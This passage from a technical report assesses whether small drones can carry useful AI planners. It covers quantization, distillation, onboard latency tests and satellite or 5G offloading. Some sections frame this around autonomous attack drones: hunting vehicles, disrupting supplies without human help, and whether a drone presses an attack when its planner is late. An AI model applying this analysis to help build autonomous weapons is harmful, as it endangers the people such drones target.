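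Kim (2026), in *NariQ*, got much better results with a larger model, Qwen3.8-27B, and a method designed for agents. The main test was DeepSWE, a set of 113 software engineering tasks that each take an agent about 150 commands and 50 minutes on average. The original model solved 44 tasks. Kim's quantized versions solved 47 at 3 bits, 46 at 2.5 bits and 33 at 2 bits.

Kim's method starts from recordings of the full-precision model working as an agent, whereas most methods use short passages of web text. It measures the harm from rounding only on the tokens the model generated, ignoring the long files and command outputs it read. It then gives more bits to the parts of the model where rounding does the most harm.

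The measured loss in performance depends as much on the test as on the compression method. Another developer's 3-bit version of the same model scored 96.9% on a mathematics competition, against 97.7% for the original, but solved only 63% as many DeepSWE tasks. Short tests can therefore miss most of the loss on long agent tasks. In the published results that Kim collected, no other version at 3 bits or below solved more than 72% as many tasks as the original.

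At 2.5 bits the model takes up 8.4 GB, which leaves several gigabytes free on a 16 GB module. The Jetson Orin NX could produce at most about 12 tokens per second with it. Kim has not yet shrunk the cache and expects to need that step before long sessions fit on a 16 GB graphics card. The result comes from a single model, which the method's own developer tested with one attempt per task. The uncertainty is wide enough that the 2.5-bit version could be five points worse than the original.

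If other groups reproduce the result, a small drone's memory will hold a much better planner than it could at 4 bits. The 2-bit results in both studies suggest that quantization is near its limit as a way to save memory, at least when developers apply it after training.

### Training a small model to imitate a large one

To distill an agent, a developer usually starts by recording a large "teacher" model as it works through many tasks, saving each thought, command and result. The developer then trains a small "student" model to reproduce what the teacher wrote at each step, given everything that came before. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* (2026) explains that the student is scored only on how well it reproduces the teacher's own words. The student does not have to learn to predict the results, because the environment will supply them.

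Such a student is trained only on situations that a competent teacher gets into, so it has no examples of what to do after its own mistakes. In *ActionOPD*, Yuan, Yi and colleagues (2026) therefore let the student act, had the teacher choose an action in the same situation, and rewarded the student for choosing an equivalent one. The student's reasoning did not have to match the teacher's wording.

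One distillation study trained student models of 4 and 8 billion parameters on 6,697 tool-use tasks, then tested them on four unrelated benchmarks. Distillation improved the 8-billion-parameter student but left it far below the teacher in general ability. With the better of two teachers, the student's average score rose from 35.6% to 40.0%, compared with 71.2% for the teacher. On the harder tasks in AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, the teacher completed 74.8% and the student 7.7%.

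Students do far better when the task is narrow and recurring. Gan (2026), in *Learning to Act with Task Progress*, used ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores such as heating a cup and putting it on a table. After 808 demonstrations, a student with 1.7 billion parameters completed 76.9% of chores it had not seen before, compared with 88.1% for its teacher. Gan also cites an earlier agent with 345 million parameters that reached 95% after 3,553 expert demonstrations. At 4 bits, that model would take up less than 0.2 GB.

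The simulation made the task easier for Gan's student models by listing the permitted actions at each step, so they only had to pick one. Student models that had to write out their own reasoning and actions completed 16.4% of the chores with the same number of demonstrations. The simplification is somewhat realistic, since a drone with a fixed set of manoeuvres could use a similar list. Such a list would be much less useful for a machine that had to invent its own approach.

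Distillation therefore helps most with machines that repeat one kind of job. Hunting for one type of vehicle along a road is more like the tasks in ALFWorld than those in AppWorld, while disrupting a town's supplies without human help is more like the tasks in AppWorld.

### The densing law

Small models also improve because developers train them on more and better data. Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*, measured this with a quantity they call capability density:

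capability density = effective parameters ÷ actual parameters

A model's effective parameter count is the size that a reference model from a fixed family would need to match its test scores. Its density is that count divided by its actual parameter count, so a 4-billion-parameter model that scores as well as a 12-billion-parameter reference model has a density of 3.

To find effective sizes, the researchers trained six small models with between 5 million and 800 million parameters and fitted a curve showing how prediction error on the test answers falls with more parameters and training data. These models were too weak to score much above chance, so the researchers used stronger existing models to fit a second curve relating prediction error to test score. They could then convert any model's test score to a prediction error, and that error to an effective size, assuming the reference model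 was trained on a trillion tokens.

They applied this to 29 open-weight models released from February 2023 onwards, using five text benchmarks covering general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. They then fitted a line to the densest models available at each date:

ln(maximum density) = A × days + B

"Densing Law of LLMs" estimated that the maximum density of language models, a measure of capability per parameter, grew by about 0.7% a day, doubling roughly every 3.3 months. At that rate, matching a given score would take about a twelfth as many parameters a year later. MiniCPM, a 2.4-billion-parameter model from February 2024, matched or beat a 7-billion-parameter model from the previous September.

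Compressing an existing model did not usually raise its density. Of the pruned or distilled models the researchers checked, only Gemma-2-9B was denser than its original. They suspected that developers had not trained the compressed models for long enough. Most of the density gains described by the law therefore came from better training data and methods, which a developer can use without access to a stronger teacher model.

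### Why rare facts do not shrink

Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, looked for the same trend in factual memory and did not find it. Li wrote 1,400 questions at seven levels of obscurity, with help from a language model and public databases. Li chose facts that a model could not work out from other facts, such as the year a museum opened or a little-known computer scientist's field.

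Li then fitted the scores of 100 open-weight models, released between September 2023 and June 2026, to their size and age:

accuracy = a + b × log₁₀(parameters) + c × months

Li estimated that factual accuracy at a fixed model size rose by 0.13 percentage points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33, so Li could not distinguish the increase from zero. If factual memory had followed the densing law, with the doubling time of 3.5 months that Li gives, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points a month. In a closely related fit, a tenfold increase in parameters raised accuracy by about 16 points.

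Skills can be compressed because one rule can cover a huge number of cases. A short program can find the quickest route through any road network, but it still needs a stored map of the roads. Better training can likewise teach a small model to reason more efficiently, but it can't help the model deduce the year a particular bridge opened. Even if the range is already narrowed to between 1500 and 2025, identifying the year takes about 9 more bits of information.

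Earlier experiments cited by Li found that language models store about 2 to 4 bits of fact per parameter, so an 8-billion-parameter model can hold 2 to 4 GB of facts at most. Extreme quantization should also make a model lose some facts, since a parameter stored in 2 bits can't carry more than 2 bits of information. Mixture-of-experts models don't avoid this limit. Li found that their factual scores followed the total number of parameters, which determines how much memory they need, more closely than the number active for each token.

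Li's finding of a trend "indistinguishable from zero" does not rule out growth in factual density. The top of the confidence interval corresponds to a doubling about every 14 months, which is slower than the densing law's rate but faster than the growth of onboard memory. Li counted refusals as wrong answers, and some newer models refuse more often, which could hide a real gain in knowledge. Li's fit also describes the average model rather than the best ones, which the densing law tracks.

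The contrast with reasoning holds despite these doubts. Li ran the same kind of fit on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions that depend heavily on reasoning, and found that scores at a fixed model size rose by about 2 points a month. Scores on SimpleQA, a test of factual recall, rose by 0.03 points a month, although only ten models had published scores on it.

### Looking facts up onboard

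A drone can store facts on a solid-state drive instead of in the model. A one-terabyte drive weighs a few grams, and the compressed text of English Wikipedia takes up only about 25 GB. Such a drive is too slow for a large model's parameters, which must be read repeatedly, but a reference page has to be fetched only once. Research that Li cites found that looking facts up works on less popular subjects where a model's own memory fails.

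The machine can also look up procedures. In *Agent Memory Distillation* (2026), a large teacher model writes down the workflows it used to complete tasks. A student model with 4 or 8 billion parameters gets the relevant workflows in its prompt, and if it makes an error with a tool, it also gets notes on that tool. *A Comprehensive Survey of Agent Distillation across Models, Artifacts, and Harnesses* (2026) counts this as a form of distillation, along with building the teacher's knowledge into the control software around the student.

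Looking things up takes some skill, however. A planner has to identify a bridge's weight limit as relevant before it can search for it, and a model with more stored knowledge about bridges is more likely to do so. *Progress-Aware Distillation for Mitigating Stagnation in Small Language Model Agents* describes a case in which a distilled 1.7-billion-parameter student kept trying similar, useless search queries on a task where its teacher made steady progress. Retrieved pages also take up working memory. Ten pages of 1,000 tokens each would add about 1.3 GB to the cache of the 8-billion-parameter model in the earlier calculations.

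Stored reference material can make up for a small model's poor memory when someone can anticipate the facts it will need. Whoever prepares a mission can load maps, equipment manuals and pictures of targets in advance, and a detector doesn't need encyclopedic knowledge. Poor memory is a handicap mainly when the model has to notice something nobody prepared it for, and even then stored text would help if the model searched it sensibly. The inability to compress facts into a small model is therefore weak protection by itself.

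### How far small models trail the frontier

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in August 2025 that the best models that can run on a single gaming graphics card, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, trailed frontier models by 6 to 12 months. Epoch warned that the real lag might be somewhat longer because developers are more likely to tune small open models to particular benchmarks.

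Open-weight models are closer to the frontier when their size is not limited. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in May 2026 that they had lagged it by an average of four months since January. The lag was longer in more specialised areas, at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. Some of these models are far too large for any Jetson module. DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, would need 800 GB of memory at 4 bits per parameter.

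Even the RTX 5090 graphics card is a poor stand-in for a drone's computer. It can draw 575 watts, about six times what a 1-kilogram quadcopter needs to hover, and it reads memory more than 17 times as fast as an Orin NX, so a small drone's lag should be longer than the card's. A truck could power a T5000, which has four times the card's 32 GB of memory and can therefore hold larger models, though it would run them more slowly.

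Epoch has not published a fitted estimate of how far models that need only 8 to 16 GB of memory lag behind the frontier, but the scores behind its 2025 estimate include several models of that size. For each, the table gives the time since one of Epoch's listed frontier models first scored at least as high. MMLU-Pro is a broad test of academic knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | Released | Parameters | Size at 4 bits | GPQA Diamond | Lag | MMLU-Pro | Lag |
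|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi 4 Reasoning Plus | April 2025 | 15 billion | 7.5 GB | 69% | 5 months | 76% | 6 months |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | May 2025 | 8 billion | 4 GB | 61% | 8 months | 74% | 12 months |
| Hunyuan 4B | August 2025 | 4 billion | 2 GB | 61% | 11 months | 52% | 17 months |

These lags are shorter than the difference in hardware would suggest, and those of the two larger models are within or below the range Epoch gave for the graphics card. But the three small models were picked from the better ones on a list, so the lags show what was possible more than what was typical. Some frontier models on the list also have no MMLU-Pro score, which could make the lags on that test look too short. A year earlier, small models were much further behind. Llama 3.1-8B, from July 2024, scored 26% on GPQA Diamond, less than GPT-4 had scored 13 months before.

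Epoch's graphics-card estimate includes many models of around 32 billion parameters. At 2.5 bits per parameter, such a model would take up 10 GB, so if Kim's result holds for other models, a 16 GB module could hold much of what the card ran in 2025.

A small model can match last year's frontier models on a benchmark and still be too slow to use the same ability in flight, because benchmark scores usually don't reflect response time. In tests by Lian and colleagues, a 4-billion-parameter model at 4 bits wrote about 7,200 tokens of reasoning per GPQA question. An Orin NX would need at least 140 seconds to generate that many tokens, and a drone flying at 15 metres per second would travel 2.1 kilometres in that time.

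### From test scores to physical competence

Tuning to benchmarks probably makes small models look better than they are. Xiao and colleagues acknowledged that some developers optimise heavily for the tests in the study, which would inflate both the scores and the density figures. The choice of test can also matter a lot. Hunyuan 4B matched OpenAI's o1-mini on GPQA Diamond but scored 22 points lower on MMLU-Pro. Either tuning or a lack of stored knowledge in such a small model could explain the gap, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which.

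Scoring errors can also change a result. Prejzner initially found that performance collapsed between 4 and 3 bits, but the test was marking correct calculations as wrong because of rounding in the answers. After Prejzner fixed the scoring, the collapse appeared between 3 and 2 bits. With 3-bit models still usable, a builder with a 16 GB module could try a 32-billion-parameter model instead of stopping at 24 billion.

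Almost all of these tests also describe the situation to the model in text. In ALFWorld, the student model reads that a cup is on the counter, whereas a robot has to find the cup in a camera image and then pick it up. Epoch's furniture test is closer to a robot's task because it uses images, but it has only 60 photographs from three pieces of furniture, and the model doesn't handle any parts. A planner that scores well on text could fail on a drone because it misreads a blurred image or because the wind makes its plan impossible. The scores are therefore better evidence of what a small model can plan than of what a machine running it can do.

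## Tests of AI models on drone and robot computers

Researchers have begun to test how quickly AI models produce output on the computers that drones and robots carry, and whether the machine can act on that output in time. Most researchers measure a model's speed on a laboratory bench or connect it to a simulated robot, and very few have tested one on a drone in flight.

### Calculated and measured speed

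Several of the tests use π0, a 2.7-billion-parameter vision-language-action model for robot arms. Its vision encoder turns camera images into tokens, and a language model processes these along with the instruction. A small "action expert" then refines random numbers into a sequence of 50 movements in ten passes.

*How Fast Can I Run My VLA?* (Jiang, Clemons and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast π0 could run on different chips. Its tool, VLA-Perf, breaks the model into operations and, for each one, counts the time for whichever takes longer, doing the arithmetic or reading the data from memory.

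One run of the model takes 53 milliseconds on a Jetson Thor, or 19 runs per second. The action expert takes half of that time, although it has only a ninth of the parameters, because the processor rereads its parameters for each of the ten passes. Nvidia's B100, a data-centre chip, would need about 3 milliseconds per run.

These calculated speeds are best cases that assume perfect software. Other engineers tuned a version of π0 for the RTX 4090 graphics card, and it reached 73–83% of the calculated speed on that card. In *Characterizing Vision-Language-Action Models across XPUs*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) timed π0 on a bench and found that standard software is much slower. They also tried compiling the model, which merges its many small operations into fewer large ones.

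| Chip | Calculated best case | Measured, standard software | Measured, compiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 4090 | 31 ms | 102 ms | 35 ms |
| Jetson Thor | 53 ms | 246 ms | 163 ms |
| Jetson AGX Orin | – | 921 ms | – |

After compiling, the model ran in close to the calculated minimum time on the graphics card, but took three times the calculated minimum on the Thor. Most of this gap is probably due to software, though the set-ups may also have differed in details such as the number of cameras.

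Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *VLA-HWBench*, closed most of the gap. They ran π0.5, a successor to π0 with 4 billion parameters, on a Thor. Each run took 318 milliseconds with standard software. Compiling cut this to about 127, replacing the general-purpose software with code written for such models cut it to about 71, and storing parameters in as few as 4 bits cut it to 44. Their version used two camera images and produced 10 movements, so it required less computation than the π0 in the calculation. A test with standard software can therefore make a robot's computer look seven times slower than it needs to be, and it proves a compute limit only if nobody will tune the software.

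Switching to 4 bits may make a robot less likely to finish its tasks. Xu and colleagues checked that the movements stayed similar to the 16-bit ones, but not that the robot still finished its tasks. Zhou and colleagues tested task completion with OpenVLA, an older 7-billion-parameter model, on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks for a robot arm. At 4 bits, the model's success rate fell from 76.5% to 67.7%, and it ran only 14% faster. Agents that work in text mostly lost very little performance at 4 bits, so rounding may harm robot control more than text work.

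### Why size is a poor guide to speed

Xu and colleagues also timed 18 open models on the Thor and on an AMD chip with similar memory bandwidth. Before tuning, the time per run on the Thor ranged from 77 milliseconds for X-VLA, which has 0.9 billion parameters, to 6.3 seconds for VLA-0, which has 3.8 billion. Model size accounted for only 9% of the variation in run time on the Thor and 15% on the AMD chip. GR00T N1.7, Nvidia's model for humanoid robots, is nearly as large as VLA-0 but was 53 times faster.

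The difference comes from how each model produces movements. VLA-0 writes them out as numbers, one token after another. Eight movements take 208 tokens, and the computer reads the model once for each token. GR00T refines the whole sequence of movements together in a few passes. Producing the movements was the slowest stage in 14 of the 19 versions.

Even after tuning, memory bandwidth limits the speed of that stage, so a chip with more peak operations per second would not help. The Thor does between 20 and 150 calculations for each byte of parameters it reads, and it would have to do at least 1,900 before arithmetic became the bottleneck. Such a chip would also not speed up the preparation of camera images, which the ordinary processor does before the graphics processor can start. This preparation took up 12% of GR00T's running time at first and 39% once the other stages were faster. About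 a third of that preparation time was spent waking idle processor cores.

The simulated arm carries out 20 movements a second, so a model keeps up if it spends less than 50 milliseconds on each movement. Ten of the 19 versions managed this on the Thor, but some did so by producing long sequences of movements, which makes the result less impressive. In its standard form, π0.5 produces 50 movements at a time, and the robot spends two and a half seconds carrying them all out based on one set of images. That may be fine for an arm over a table, but a drone flying at 15 metres per second would cover nearly 40 metres before it took account of anything new.

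### Edge chips and data-centre chips

*Cross-Platform Scaling of Vision-Language-Action Models from Edge to Cloud GPUs* (Taherin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compared a Jetson AGX Orin with four data-centre chips, measuring models' speed in bench tests and their success in LIBERO's simulated tasks. The fastest model, the researchers' own 7-billion-parameter VOTE-MLP4, produced 56 movements per second on the Orin and 475 on an H100. OpenVLA, a model of about the same size, produced 1.2 per second on the Orin and about 7 on the H100.

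For controlling a robot arm, the choice of model mattered more than the choice of chip. The H100 was six to nine times as fast as the Orin with either model, but switching from OpenVLA to the newer VOTE-MLP4 made the Orin 46 times as fast and raised the success rate from 76.5% to 94%. An Orin running VOTE-MLP4 was much faster than an H100 running OpenVLA.

VOTE-MLP4 also ran faster on the Orin than on a V100, an older data-centre chip, where it produced only 32 movements per second. Software that suits newer chips is a more likely explanation than the V100's memory bandwidth, which Taherin and colleagues give as a partial cause. The V100 reads memory more than four times as fast as the Orin.

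Cheaper boards are far slower. *Cloud to Edge* (Renney, Trad and colleagues, 2026) timed small language models on computers costing roughly $100 to $450, using a fixed text prompt and no robot tasks. A Jetson Orin Nano drawing 12–13 watts produced about 9 tokens per second with models of 1.5 billion parameters. A Raspberry Pi 5 without an accelerator produced about 0.3. The Jetson's memory bandwidth would allow more than 100 tokens per second with models of that size, so the standard software reached less than a tenth of the speed the hardware could support.

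A drone can use more energy hovering while it waits for an answer than its computer uses to generate the answer. At 9 tokens per second, a 200-token answer takes 22 seconds and uses about 230 joules. A 1-kilogram quadcopter that needs 90 watts to hover would use about 2,000 joules in the same time.

### When a larger model makes a drone less capable

Larger models usually give better answers but take longer to respond. *Stress-Query and Temporal Reliability of Vision-Language Models as copilots* (Sodre, Barcelona and colleagues, 2026) tested this trade-off with a simulated drone that had to follow a route with damaged or ambiguous markings. A simple program steered the drone using the lines and gates it found in the camera image. Every 5 to 30 seconds, the program sent an image to a vision-language model, which could advise it, for example, to turn. Without a model, the drone never completed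 the route.

The researchers ran three models on a desktop computer and then on a laptop, which stood in for a drone's computer. The laptop's graphics chip had 6 GB of memory.

| Model size | Desktop: answer time | Desktop: success | Laptop: answer time | Laptop: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion | 0.7 s | 95% | 2.4 s | 80% |
| 8 billion | 3.3 s | 100% | 11.5 s | 40% |
| 11 billion | 3.3 s | 100% | 31.4 s | 31% |

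On the desktop the two larger models were the better advisers. On the laptop their advice was about a place the drone had already left. Sodre and colleagues estimate how late an answer can be and still help:

longest useful delay = distance the drone can stray and still recover ÷ speed

The corridor allowed an error of about 2.5 metres and the drone flew at 0.5 metres per second, so the model had to answer within 5 seconds. Only the smallest model answered that quickly on the laptop. With the largest, the drone strayed up to 35 metres. At 15 metres per second, the same 2.5-metre margin would leave a sixth of a second. At that speed, a drone in open sky with 50 metres to spare would have just over three seconds.

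Changing the model changes both the delay and the quality of the advice. In *End-to-End Vision-Language-Action Policies for Autonomous Lunar Rover Docking*, Huang and Gao (2026) kept the model the same and varied only how often it ran. Their simulated Moon rover used a 4-billion-parameter model to steer around boulders and people to a docking port. When the model chose a new path every 2 metres, the rover docked in 90% of trials. When it chose one every 8 metres, the rate fell to 72%, and collisions and other contact with hazards rose from 9% to 21%.

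Zhou and colleagues saw a much steeper drop on a real two-armed robot. They had π0 start refining its movements using camera images from one cycle earlier, then switch to the new images partway through. When five of the ten passes used old images, the robot put a block in a bowl in 88% of trials, compared with 92% normally. With seven, it succeeded in half the trials, and with nine, in 10%.

These experiments make it plausible that delay caused the failures in the drone test, but the exact percentages are less reliable. Only 16.5% of the smallest model's answers on the laptop were in the format the steering program required, and the program discarded the rest. So the drone reached 80% with usable answers arriving at most once every half minute on average. Software that restricts a model to valid answers might well raise that figure. The study planned 30 flights for each model on each computer,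 but neither 31% nor 95% corresponds to a whole number of flights out of 30.

The laptop is also an imperfect substitute for a drone's computer. At 4 bits per parameter, the 11-billion-parameter model needs at least 5.5 GB of memory, so the laptop had to keep moving data to and from slower memory. A 16 GB Orin NX would hold the whole model, and its memory bandwidth would allow up to 18 tokens per second. With good software, a drone might get its answer much sooner than the laptop did.

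### A model designed for onboard flight

In *VLA-AN*, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) built a system for an Orin NX computer and flew it on two drones. The computer module and its fittings added about 80 grams, and the module ran in a 30-watt mode. The researchers considered a Jetson Thor too heavy. They tried models with 2, 3 and 7 billion parameters, trained on more than 100,000 flight paths, many of them through photorealistic reconstructions of real places.

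The first version took 4.1 seconds per decision. The vision encoder took more than half of that time because the module ran parts of it on its ordinary processor. After the researchers rewrote the slow parts, each decision took 0.49 seconds, so the drone could choose a new waypoint about twice a second.

In simulation, the drone found a named object in 98.1% of trials and completed longer routes in 85.7%. It followed a moving target in 82% of trials, although tracking made up less than 1% of its training data. Wu and colleagues describe the success rates in real flights as "comparable" but give no figures. The real drones carried out instructions such as turning left, heading for a yellow cabinet and then finding a clock icon.

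This is good evidence that a small drone can find and follow something that a person describes in words, with no link to a larger computer. It is weaker evidence about planning, because the model spent 0.23 seconds of each decision writing its answer, which is enough for about seven tokens at the speed of the 2-billion-parameter version. Seven tokens are enough for a waypoint, but a 200-token chain of reasoning would take the same version more than 6 seconds and the 7-billion-parameter version 22 seconds. Even after tuning, the 7-billion-parameter version ran at about a third of the speed that the module's memory bandwidth allows, so further speedups may be possible.

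### The surveys' verdict

Such flights are still unusual. *Vision-Language Navigation for Aerial Robots* (Xia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on drones that follow spoken or written directions, found that most systems rely on a computer on the ground and that the few onboard attempts respond too slowly for practical flight. Xia, Zhou and colleagues, several of whom work at the Chinese Academy of Military Sciences, describe running everything on the drone as the field's "ultimate goal". *Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026), by Chen, Zheng and colleagues, most of whom work for the drone maker Autel Robotics, also lists limited onboard hardware among the main obstacles to real-world use.

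AI models running on onboard computers are perhaps not always too slow. One of the onboard systems that Xia and colleagues cite, GRaD-Nav++, completed 67% of familiar tasks and 50% of new ones in real flights. Two or three decisions a second were also enough for the drones that Wu and colleagues flew, because a faster program handled the obstacles.

Xia and colleagues also collected results on long routes that suggest computing power is only part of the problem. On one benchmark of simulated city flights, the best system reached its goal in 11.7% of unfamiliar scenes, even though stopping within 20 metres counted as success. On the hardest part of another benchmark, the best success rate was 24.6%. Many of these systems used models too large for a small drone to carry, so even a drone with a perfect link to a data centre would have failed most of the time. The surveys date from April 2026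 and some of the models they cover were already old, so current ones would probably do better. If they do, the onboard computer will become a more important limit on drones.

### A slow planner above a fast controller

The usual remedy for delay is to divide the work. A large model analyzes the scene every so often and sets a short-term goal, such as a waypoint. A small, fast program steers towards the goal and keeps the machine from crashing in the meantime. When the large model produces a new goal, the small program switches to it.

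In the laptop tests, the steering program ran 30 to 50 times a second and slowed the drone while waiting for an answer. It also saved the drone's positions so that the drone could go back if the answer arrived after it had passed a turning. Wu and colleagues used a program that checks the planned path against a depth image and bends the path away from obstacles. Xia and colleagues consider such layered designs the closest to practical use, partly because they fit onto existing flight software, though a bad goal from the planner still sends the drone to the wrong place.

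Splitting the work adds little speed when both layers share a chip. Jiang and colleagues calculated that a Thor could update π0's movements 28 times a second instead of 19 if the language model ran only five times a second, and 25 times if it ran ten times a second.

A machine can also save computing by running the planner only when necessary. Huang and Gao trained their model to predict how far the rover could safely go before the model had to run again. This cut the number of runs by about half, and the rover still docked in 90% of trials. Each run took 0.23 seconds on a desktop graphics card, and they calculated that it would take at least 0.34 seconds on a Thor.

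With this design, a slow model no longer stops a drone from flying well, but it does delay any change of plan, so the developer has to decide what the drone does while it waits. A delivery drone can hover. An attack drone could break off if the planner has not confirmed the target in time, or it could carry on with its last instruction. Carrying on needs no more computing than breaking off, but it makes the drone more dangerous.

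### How much delay each task can bear

In most of these tests, the models fitted in memory and the first problem was delay. Tasks that need a short answer about what the camera sees now, such as following a target or picking up a cup, ran fast enough on robot hardware once engineers had chosen a suitable model and tuned the software. Tasks that need a long answer were still too slow. Nobody in these studies gave a drone a broad goal and left it to work out the steps on its own computer. The longest instructions Wu and colleagues report spelled out each stage for the drone.

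These tests probably make onboard computers look slower than they have to be and the models look more reliable than they are. The laptop and single-board tests and the first round of timings by Xu and colleagues used standard software, which is slower than tuned software. The simulated flights leave out much of the wind, blur and vibration that a real drone meets. Tuning the software can fix the first error fairly quickly, but fixing the second requires flight testing, which is slow and damages drones.

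None of these tests let the drone land while it waited for the model's output. If the drone in the laptop tests had landed before querying the model, the 31 seconds the 11-billion-parameter model took to respond would have done no harm.

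## Tests of remote links between machine and data centre

Offloading lets a drone use a model too large to run on board, but only if the link is good enough. The link has to carry the model's input, return the answer in time to be useful, and stay up for as long as the drone needs the model.

Bandwidth and delay combine in one sum:

delay = data sent ÷ upload speed + round trip of the link + time the model takes to answer

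Upload speed matters more than download speed here, because the camera is on the drone and the answer is short.

### One image over a slow radio

In *Onboard Lightweight LLM Reasoning for Human-Aware Safe UAV Navigation*, Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue for onboard computing by calculating the delay over a remote link. Their field radio uploads about 100 kilobits per second, so a small camera image of 800 kilobits takes 8 seconds to send. Three OpenAI models running in the cloud then took 1.6 to 2.8 seconds on average to answer. A drone moving at 1 metre per second would fly about 10 metres before receiving the answer. The researchers therefore put a 0.5-billion-parameter language model on a 16 GB Orin NX, where it answers in about 0.8 seconds.

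Another program describes the camera image in about 30 tokens, and the onboard model only judges whether an object is likely to move and how much room the drone should give it. In simulated landings near moving people, this raised the success rate from 34% to 96%. The model could consult a database of safety notes. Without that database, the success rate fell to 6%, far worse than with no language model.

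The 10-metre example makes the link look worse than it needs to be, because it sends the cloud model an image while the onboard language model reads only a text description of roughly 1,000 bits. The same slow radio could send that description in a hundredth of a second, and a cloud model could answer in under 3 seconds, although it would benefit from seeing the image too.

The drone also stores each answer, so it queries the language model only once for each kind of object. In 20 simulated flights through a town, it encountered only people, cars and trucks. It already had answers for all three, so it never queried the model in flight. A model in a data centre could have written those answers before the flights.

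### The same image over mobile broadband and satellite

Faster links change the result even if the drone does send the image. Mehmood, Ho and colleagues (*ReDrone5G*, 2026) flew a real drone over a public 5G network in Turkey. It sent video at an average of 5.6 megabits per second, and a command and its acknowledgement took 98 milliseconds. *Today's Bulletin* (TechAfrica News, 2026) reports a worldwide average upload speed of 14.78 megabits per second for ordinary phone users, with a delay of 24 milliseconds.

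Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, had a median upload speed of 16.91 megabits per second in the United States in 2025, according to Telecompetitor's *Starlink median U.S. speeds still short of federal minimums*. A Starlink executive said its median delay worldwide was about 26 milliseconds.

The table applies these figures to the 800-kilobit image and uses 2.4 seconds for the cloud model, the middle of the three averages Cai and colleagues measured. At 1 metre per second, the total delay in seconds equals the distance flown in metres.

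| Link | Upload speed | Time to send image | Total delay | Distance at 15 m/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Field radio | 0.1 Mbit/s | 8 s | 10.4 s | 156 m |
| Public 5G, measured on a drone | 5.6 Mbit/s | 0.14 s | 2.7 s | 40 m |
| Average mobile connection | 14.8 Mbit/s | 0.05 s | 2.5 s | 37 m |
| Starlink, United States | 16.9 Mbit/s | 0.05 s | 2.5 s | 37 m |
| No link, 0.5-billion-parameter model onboard | – | – | 0.8 s | 12 m |

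On the three faster links, the model's answering time makes up at least 90% of the delay, so a better radio would hardly help. The small onboard model is still the quickest, but it does much less. A 2-billion-parameter vision-language model that Cai and colleagues ran on the Orin NX took 2.8 seconds. A drone could get an answer from a far larger model over mobile broadband in about the same time. That answer would also arrive within the 5-second limit in the simulated corridor where the larger models on a laptop answered too late.

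The network accounts for a larger share of the delay when the remote model is small and fast. In the tests described in *NaVIDA* (2026), a robot sent camera images over the internet to a server with an RTX 4090 graphics card, which sent back movement commands. The delay was slight, and most of it came from the network.

The phone and Starlink figures are probably optimistic for drones, because they come from ordinary customers, many of whom use a fixed dish or a phone at street level. Distance from the data centre adds relatively little delay. Starlink's slowest national figure was 282 milliseconds, in the Marshall Islands, according to RCR Wireless' *Starlink is winning the LEO-based internet race in major markets* (2026). That would add only about a quarter of a second to the total. The fastest geostationary satellites, which orbit much higher, took more than twice as long, but that delay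 is still tolerable for planning a route.

### Continuous video and gaps in coverage

Live video needs far more bandwidth than an occasional image. The stream in the Turkish trial would have needed the combined bandwidth of 56 of the field radios that Cai and colleagues used. The video reached the ground station in 78 milliseconds on average, in which time a drone flying at 15 metres per second moves 1.2 metres. Where coverage is good, a large computer on the ground can therefore receive the video almost live. However, the trial tested only easy conditions, with the drone at most 100 metres away and no higher than about 25 metres.

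A link with a good average speed can also be poor at times. According to IEEE ComSoc Technology Blog's *Highlights from Ookla’s U.S. Speedtest Connectivity Report*, T-Mobile was the most consistent mobile network in the United States in the first half of 2026. It reached at least 5 megabits per second for downloads and 1 for uploads in 89.7% of tests, so about one test in ten fell short. At 1 megabit per second, a single image takes 0.8 seconds to send, and the link could not carry the Turkish video stream.

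Movement and terrain cause some of these gaps. *Curated Wireless Datasets for Aerial Network Research* (2025) includes measurements in which data speeds dropped where devices passed from one part of the network to the next. *5G Aero* (2025) describes flights in which control message delays spiked when the drone had no clear line of sight to the base station. The effect was small while the drone hovered, when only one message took more than 40 milliseconds, and larger when it moved.

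### Robots that tolerate late answers

Developers can also train a robot to cope with old information. In *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational Specialization*, Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026) split a robot's control between a 7-billion-parameter model in the cloud and a small program onboard. The cloud model uses an image that may be out of date to work out what the task requires. The onboard program combines the latest result it has received with the current camera image, without waiting for the cloud model to send a new one.

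During training, the researchers gave the cloud model both a current image and an older one, but in each case the system had to produce the correct movement for the present moment. This pushed the cloud model to use information that changes slowly, such as the goal, and left exact positions to the onboard program.

A further test used a real robot arm to move objects, some of them already in motion. With one second of extra delay, the arm succeeded in 80% of trials with still objects and 70% with moving ones. A rival method designed for delays failed every time. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but a larger set of simulated tests showed a similar gap.

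A small onboard program therefore makes a slow link much more useful, but it still relies on the cloud model for the task itself. Peng and colleagues tested delay but did not test a complete loss of contact. Irregular delays may be harder to handle than steady ones. *AsyncShield* (2026), which describes an onboard add-on for cloud navigation models, identifies irregular delays as a common cause of failure.

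Querying the remote model less often also reduces the load on a link. In *Action Deviation-Aware Inference for Low-Latency Wireless Robots* (2025), a small model on a laptop proposed the actions and sent only some of them to a larger model on a server for checking.

### CoDrone

*CoDrone* (Chen, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) divided the work among three computers. A Jetson Nano, the cheapest of Nvidia's older modules, stood in for the drone's computer and ran a small network that turned each grey camera image into a steering angle and an estimated risk of collision. A nearby server with an RTX 4090 could run the same network along with a larger model that estimates how far away things are. A large vision-language model in the cloud helped when the drone got stuck.

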